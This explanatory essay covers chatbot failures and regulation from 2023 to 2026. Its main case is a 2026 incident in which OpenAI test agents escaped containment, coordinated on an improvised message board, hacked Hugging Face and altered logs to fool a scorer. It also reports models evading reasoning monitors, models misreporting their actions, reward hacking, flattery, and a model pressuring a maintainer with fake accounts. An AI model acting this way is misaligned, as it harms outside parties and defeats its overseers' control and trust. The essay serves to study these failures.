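Governments learned something from COVID-19, but they did little compared with the harm it caused. Most of the obstacles also appeared in the earlier cases. If a laboratory releases a virus, nearly all of the harm falls on people who had no connection with the laboratory. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, so there is no deadline for reform. Rich countries also had a workaround during the last one, which was to buy vaccines before everyone else. And no gatekeeper can make a powerful country take part. The United States rejected the amended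 outbreak rules in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

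## Chatbot failures from 2023 to 2026: quick fixes first, lawsuits and laws later

Between 2023 and 2026, chatbots threatened users, flattered them, praised Hitler and made sexual images of real people, and families blamed chatbots for suicides. The companies usually changed something within days or weeks. Lawsuits and new laws took months or years, and mostly followed incidents with an identifiable victim.

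### Microsoft's limit on long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using technology from OpenAI. Within about a week, users were posting conversations in which its replies became angry or fearful. Prakash (2023) describes one in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out to be a journalist. Other replies included threats to report people to the police or kill them. The chatbot often called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it.

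On 17 February, ten days after unveiling the product, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long, hostile exchange gives it a lot of hostile text to continue. In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft explained that long sessions had confused the model in a handful of cases that its internal testing would not typically have found. The chatbot also began refusing personal questions, including "How are you?", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

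Many users asked for longer conversations. Five days after imposing the limit, Microsoft raised it to six questions per conversation and 60 a day, as Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported.

The limit prevented long conversations but did not change the model that had produced the threats. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern says that people have since seen similar personas in other models, including Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The most striking examples came from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Meta had not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Gwern attributes the similarity to articles and posts about Sydney that ended up in later models' training data. These reports are anecdotal, and a user who wants a model to imitate Sydney can usually coax it into doing so. If the explanation is right, though, the publicity helped spread the behaviour.

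### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (too eager to please). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

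OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. The score combines several measures, called reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

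- If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6.
- If users' ratings make up 30% of the score, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The flattering answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, and wins.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

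Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI responded quickly, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also promised to hold back models with personality or honesty problems, even when their metrics looked good.

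Those promises went beyond a patch because they addressed the missing test, which was one reason the fault had reached the public. But they bound only OpenAI, and the rollback did not eliminate GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network, X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the antisemitic posts that followed, some of which invoked Hitler.

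According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a 7 July update that had accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.

Musk gave a different explanation. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model, the large model that Grok runs on, to be much better. If Musk was right, deleting a few instructions was a workaround, because it didn't change what the model had learned. The July posts were one of four incidents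 that Czopek discusses, so xAI had already had several chances to find a lasting repair.

### Grok's sexual images of real people

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. At the peak in early January, they did this thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Some of the photographs were of children, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. She also cites a report that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

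By mid-January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) noted that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not a separate Grok assistant on X.

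Reporters kept finding that the restrictions failed. Nine journalists tested Grok after the announcement for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It still produced sexualised images, even when told that the people shown had not consented. In June, *WIRED* found dozens of sexual images and videos, some of famous women. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) summarises *WIRED*'s findings and says users had learned to avoid the filters by describing a scene indirectly.

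### Old laws and a new ban

Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It soon concluded that it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where people share material with one another or search the web. X is such a service, but someone who makes an image in the Grok app may not share it with anyone.

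Nine months later Ofcom still had no finding. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, reports that X had closed a loophole that let some accounts see pornography without an age check, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the worst cases it can also ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut a service off, though it has said it is unlikely to do this routinely.

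The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it by early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk.

The EU passed a new law before it had finished enforcing the old one. Since 2 December 2026, the new law has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also bars companies from selling a system that lacks reasonable safety measures against such use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The law is much closer to systemic reform than X's filters were, because it applies to every company selling in the EU and makes prevention a condition of sale.

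The ban became law quickly because a bill was already in progress. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to November 2025, before the outcry over Grok. Although the law banned these tools, it also gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help much unless regulators vigorously enforce existing ones.

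Britain also used a bill already before Parliament to ban nudification apps. On 6 February it became a crime there to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

xAI has fought some of these efforts. In July 2026 it asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against such tools, according to National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026). That month it also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Suing a user puts the blame on the person who typed the request. Two state attorneys general blamed the product instead when they sued several of Musk's companies in November. As the title of Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) indicates, they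 allege that the companies designed Grok to make such pictures.

### The suicide cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to one of the chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of it to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

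Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide over several months and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had encountered a related weakness in Bing in 2023 and avoided it by keeping conversations short.

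Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o. When the company withdrew that update, users went back to the kind of model his parents would later sue over, because a rollback can only remove what the latest update added.

After the Raines sued, the companies did more than adjust their models:

- **Parental controls.** In September 2025 OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's, set hours when ChatGPT would be unavailable and receive alerts about signs of serious distress.
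- **Age estimation.** In January 2026 OpenAI began using people's behaviour on ChatGPT to estimate whether they were under 18, and applying stricter settings if so.
- **Exclusion.** In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

Parental controls protect only children whose parents know about them and turn them on. Age estimation reaches more children but will misjudge some of them. Excluding minors is the most thorough of the three measures, though a teenager can switch to another company's chatbot.

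California's legislature set rules for the whole market with SB 243, a companion-chatbot law that took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, months before the Raines sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October but vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred makers from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that certain harms were not foreseeable.

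### The states sue OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023.

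The eight states rely on consumer-protection law, which forbids companies to mislead their customers. They say OpenAI led people to believe it had tested ChatGPT adequately when the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, feeding delusions and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states' complaints also cover OpenAI's rogue AI agents. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The attorneys general could raise that danger in court without a new AI law, although a judge may find that it doesn't belong in a consumer case.

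OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many competitors lacked, and that no system could be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide. The states' allegations may all concern earlier events. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

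The company also said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position is convenient for a defendant, but these suits do have a real limit, because if a court orders OpenAI to change ChatGPT, a teenager can still open a different chatbot. A lawsuit against one company can, however, lead it to lobby for rules that cover its competitors. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Its competitors did not have to follow, so Meta quickly began urging them to adopt similar measures.

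### Why some failures led to laws

Nobody sued Microsoft over Sydney's threats, and legislators did not respond to them. The suicides and the Grok images had identifiable victims. Garcia and the Raines could tell a court, a reporter or a legislator what had happened to their sons. Someone whose judgement suffered slightly from a few days of chatbot flattery in April 2025 probably never knew it.

Victims also need a law to sue under. The families could use product liability and negligence law, which is much older than chatbots, and the states could use their consumer-protection statutes. Such suits make a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In May 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, told prospective investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. Ofcom, by contrast, had trouble with the separate Grok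 app because the law was written for a different product.

Legislators were also already working on California's bill, the EU's amendments and Britain's policing bill before the events that gave these proposals their final push, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. Child safety is also unusually easy to agree on. Republican attorneys general brought most of the October suits, while Democrats brought the November suits against Musk's companies.

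These cases were more serious than the others, so it is hard to tell how much the victims, the existing laws and the waiting bills each mattered. All three help most when particular people have already been harmed, and would help much less with a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Laws on catastrophic risk have therefore had to come about in a different way.

### Bug or warning?

Sydney prompted Gwern to argue that calling an incident a warning shot is a conclusion rather than a fact, and that early warnings will usually look silly. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them, because the child is weak and will almost certainly grow up to be a normal adult. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats either, but nobody can be as sure how its successors will turn out. Each patch also makes the next incident more familiar and so less alarming. People set Sydney's outbursts to music and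 shared jokes about them.

Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, after which investigators find many earlier faults that people had ignored because nothing bad followed. Relief valves had stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident, for example.

Bing fits the argument well, and so does the decision to release the GPT-4o update, when OpenAI gave more weight to satisfied users than to uneasy testers. OpenAI's response fits less well, because it publicly treated the episode as a failure of its own procedures and changed them, though nobody had forced it to. An incident can persuade the people responsible even without an obvious disaster, at least of something fairly narrow. OpenAI concluded that it needed better tests, not that it was unable to control what its training produced.

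The suicides and the Grok images are a weaker test because they involved real harm, so they weren't warning shots in Gwern's sense. Courts and legislators acted on these cases and ignored Sydney, as Gwern would expect. But most of them treated the harm as evidence about children and sexual abuse, and Idaho was unusual in referring to the collapse of civilisation.

The best reply to Gwern is that most engineering becomes safe through patches. Designers cannot foresee every fault, so they release a product, find out how it fails, repair it and add a check to catch the same fault next time. Microsoft defended its public trial of Bing on these grounds, saying it was testing with a limited group to find unusual cases. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also drew a comparison with engineering, likening OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode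 to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

Air travel became safe in much this way, but aviation regulators can order every airline that flies a faulty aircraft to repair it. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each patched only their own products. The method also depends on the company checking that its repair still works, which OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy were meant to do. With Grok, journalists did much of the checking, and some of the images that *WIRED* found in June became unavailable only after the magazine asked about them.

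## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: a patch, a recurrence and a halt

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had repaired that environment a few days earlier, after its models had misused it in much the same way. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training and changed how it supervises its most capable models.

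### Eight weeks of signals

The models were taking ExploitGym, a very hard test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give the following sequence:

- **Late May.** A team inside OpenAI saw an AI agent using a message board that the agents had improvised. It also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
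- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **4 July.** The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service.
- **5 and 6 July.** The security team found signs that an intruder had taken full control of the service. It closed the known route, withdrew a shared login and rebuilt the service.
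- **7 July.** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.
- **8 July.** Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- **19 July.** OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and the next day staff connected it to Hugging Face.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

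Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, and OpenAI did not suspect its own models at first. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, so the incident harmed OpenAI too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

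### Why the first repair was a workaround

OpenAI could make the early July repair on its own in two days. The repair ended the outage but left the cause in place. It briefly seemed to hold because the first three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent succeeded about 47 hours after the service came back.

The agents were looking for a way out because they rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

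Training had also encouraged the behaviour. Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever behaviour scores well, which is how GPT-4o had learned flattery. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the breach. Closing one route did not make that model less likely to look for another.

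The people who made the repair saw the problem as a compromised service with a previously unknown flaw, which they blocked and reported to the manufacturer on 6 July. That was a proper repair by the normal standards of computer security. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

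This explanation is incomplete, because the responders to the 27 June alert had identified the message board eight days before the repair. Both times, as at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident, somebody had the right information but it didn't reach the people deciding what to fix. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that it was still reviewing how it had handled them.

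### The halt and the new rules

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, which it had never planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it did plan to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

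OpenAI also had another reason for the halt. In early August it found that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might be capable enough at hacking to count as a "Critical" risk. OpenAI's existing policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent. It is therefore hard to say how much the breach alone would have changed. The written commitment probably helped, much as bills already in progress helped legislators respond to the Grok images.

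OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, uses software tools during reinforcement learning or testing. Automated systems examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The most severe alerts go straight to safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule still depends on people following it, and OpenAI was working on a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody responds.

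The table separates patches, which deal with a particular flaw, model or period, from structural changes to how OpenAI trains, tests and supervises its strongest models.

| Change | Type | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the routes the agents had used | Patch | Known flaws in particular software |
| Locking away the model mainly responsible | Patch | One model and its close relatives |
| Two-week training pause | Patch | Nothing permanently, but it gave staff time for other work |
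| Stronger isolation for high-risk work | Structural | Escape routes in general, including unknown ones |
| Required monitoring and the 30-minute rule | Structural | How soon staff notice trouble and stop it |
| Safety check before staff may use a new model | Structural | Whether a badly behaved model gets into use inside the company |
| Rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible | Structural | The behaviour that led to the breach |

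OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the safety check, an evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) that can block the model's internal use. The last change in the table addresses the cause most directly but is the hardest to verify, because OpenAI has to show that the new training works on tasks unlike those it used.

These changes are structural only within OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Nothing outside OpenAI obliges it to keep the changes, either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its ability to control it, and weakened that promise in February 2026.

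### Safeguards OpenAI already had

OpenAI's experiments support the view that simple measures can work. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Adding the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT could cut that rate more than 100-fold. The technical report gives a similar result for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but describes those experiments as preliminary. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI went further and said it believed its existing product safeguards would have prevented the breach.

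OpenAI had left some of these safeguards off for a good reason, since a filter that blocks hacking requests would ruin a test of how well a model can hack. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without interfering with the test. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring for this behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

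Even a 100-fold reduction might leave some danger when many agents work together. About 700 agents took part in the attack. If the safeguards had cut that number 100-fold, about seven would have remained, and one agent that finds a way in can tell the others. But agents joined the attack gradually, so with far fewer of them at the start it might never have grown. OpenAI measured how individual models behaved, which doesn't show what a large group would have done.

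The experiments show that much of the harm was avoidable without a scientific breakthrough, but not that the models had become safe. Instructions added to a product leave the model's underlying tendency in place, so anyone who runs the same model without them gets the old behaviour back.

### One model shelved, the next released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap". OpenAI also described Astra as its most aligned model so far. In an evaluation based on the breach, researchers gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoy targets nearby. Without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

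The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done.

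Giving up a planned product is stronger evidence of a change than announcing a rule, because the company loses something by doing it. When some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI released it anyway. But GPT-6.1 Astra also showed that OpenAI had not reliably fixed the cause, because more than two months after the breach the company had trained another model that did things nobody had asked it to do.

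GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, another easy fix that leaves the model unchanged, greatly reduced these omissions.

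Other results make the good scores harder to trust. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than elsewhere. If later models keep getting better at evading monitors, OpenAI's main structural change will also become less effective.

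### Warning, negligence or hype?

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It argued that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, and that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) agreed that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications.

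Some security experts saw the breach as ordinary negligence. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep objected to the claim that an AI "went rogue". He told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, that people had designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and kept it running after the warning signs appeared. Marcus Hutchins, a hacker and security expert, was suspicious of how OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

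The timeline strongly supports the charge that OpenAI was negligent. The company missed signals in May and June, and restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong. This explains why nobody stopped the agents, but it doesn't explain why they attacked another company. The same careless supervision would have done no harm if the agents had stayed within their task.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argued that the danger was largely hype. He wrote that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which had followed a logical path to an outside server. He accused journalists and researchers of repeating "AI company ad copy", because stories about dangerously powerful models also advertise how powerful the models are. Some of the reactions he collected were overheated, including a widely cited blog post that described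 the agents as founding several "civilizations" and a US congressman's reference to "kamikaze agents".

Higgins's criticism of the outside investigation also had merit. OpenAI had invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices examining events between 26 June and 13 July. That period excluded the sightings in May and OpenAI's response after the breach. The investigators did not assess how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate.

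His account of the agents' behaviour is less convincing. He suggested that they were coordinating as instructed, but OpenAI says it had meant them to work separately. In their written reasoning, some agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others called it unethical and refused to join. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions to fool the test's automatic scorer.

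Most of that evidence came from OpenAI, but the evidence of the break-in came from Hugging Face, which published a detailed account in July based on its own systems. The company counted 17,600 actions by the attacker, most of which failed, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

OpenAI could have been negligent and still have discovered a wider danger. Ordinary security practice and the threat of lawsuits might be a sufficient response if the cause was mainly one company's carelessness. But if the cause was how developers now train capable models, careful companies should be having similar trouble.

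### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other developers had similar trouble. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly went against the intentions of their developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted companies to log every such incident and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

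In another incident in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Teaching models what counts as harmful may therefore not be enough to stop them. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting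 incident* (2026).

These incidents weaken the idea that OpenAI was uniquely careless. The British case is hard to dismiss as advertising, since the institute does not sell AI models. But the institute ran its test with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. Testers may have shared a habit of giving powerful models too much freedom, which would be much easier to correct than the models' behaviour.

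### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

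The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

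Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and which policies applied. A company can have good reasons to protect information, such as details that would help someone attack its systems, and an employee can break a rule while trying to make AI safer.

The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and warned that its handling of the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly. If so, the effect could be serious even if OpenAI had grounds for the dismissals. OpenAI employees noticed what the agents were doing in May and June, but the leaders who approved the July repair did not understand that behavior. The new monitoring will produce many more alerts, and employees will still have to tell their managers when an alert is a reason to stop.

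## What governments and the industry did after July 2026

The changes OpenAI made after the breach applied only to OpenAI. Rules for every frontier developer would have to come from governments or from an agreement among the companies. By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, members of the US Congress had introduced several bills, but none had passed. The White House had obtained voluntary promises. Three American states and the European Union had binding laws, all written before the breach.

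A measure that follows an incident may not be a response to it, so the date work on it began matters as much as the date it was announced. It also matters whether companies must comply with it and whether it would have applied to the breach.

### State laws that came first

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind this approach, which is that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write later laws.

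California's SB 53 was in force during the breach but probably didn't cover most of it. The law requires developers to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and nobody at Hugging Face was hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to alter logs to fool a scorer, which might qualify. Ziosi writes that California will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

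New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, June 2026), and the governor signed it in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

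All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two, so these states were copying one another's legislation well before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

### A kill switch bill that seems to miss the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presented it as a way to stop AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and the sponsors cited the breach as an example. But they had drafted the bill before the disclosure. Its text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has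 a printing date of 13 July, which was eight days before the disclosure and the last day of the attack.

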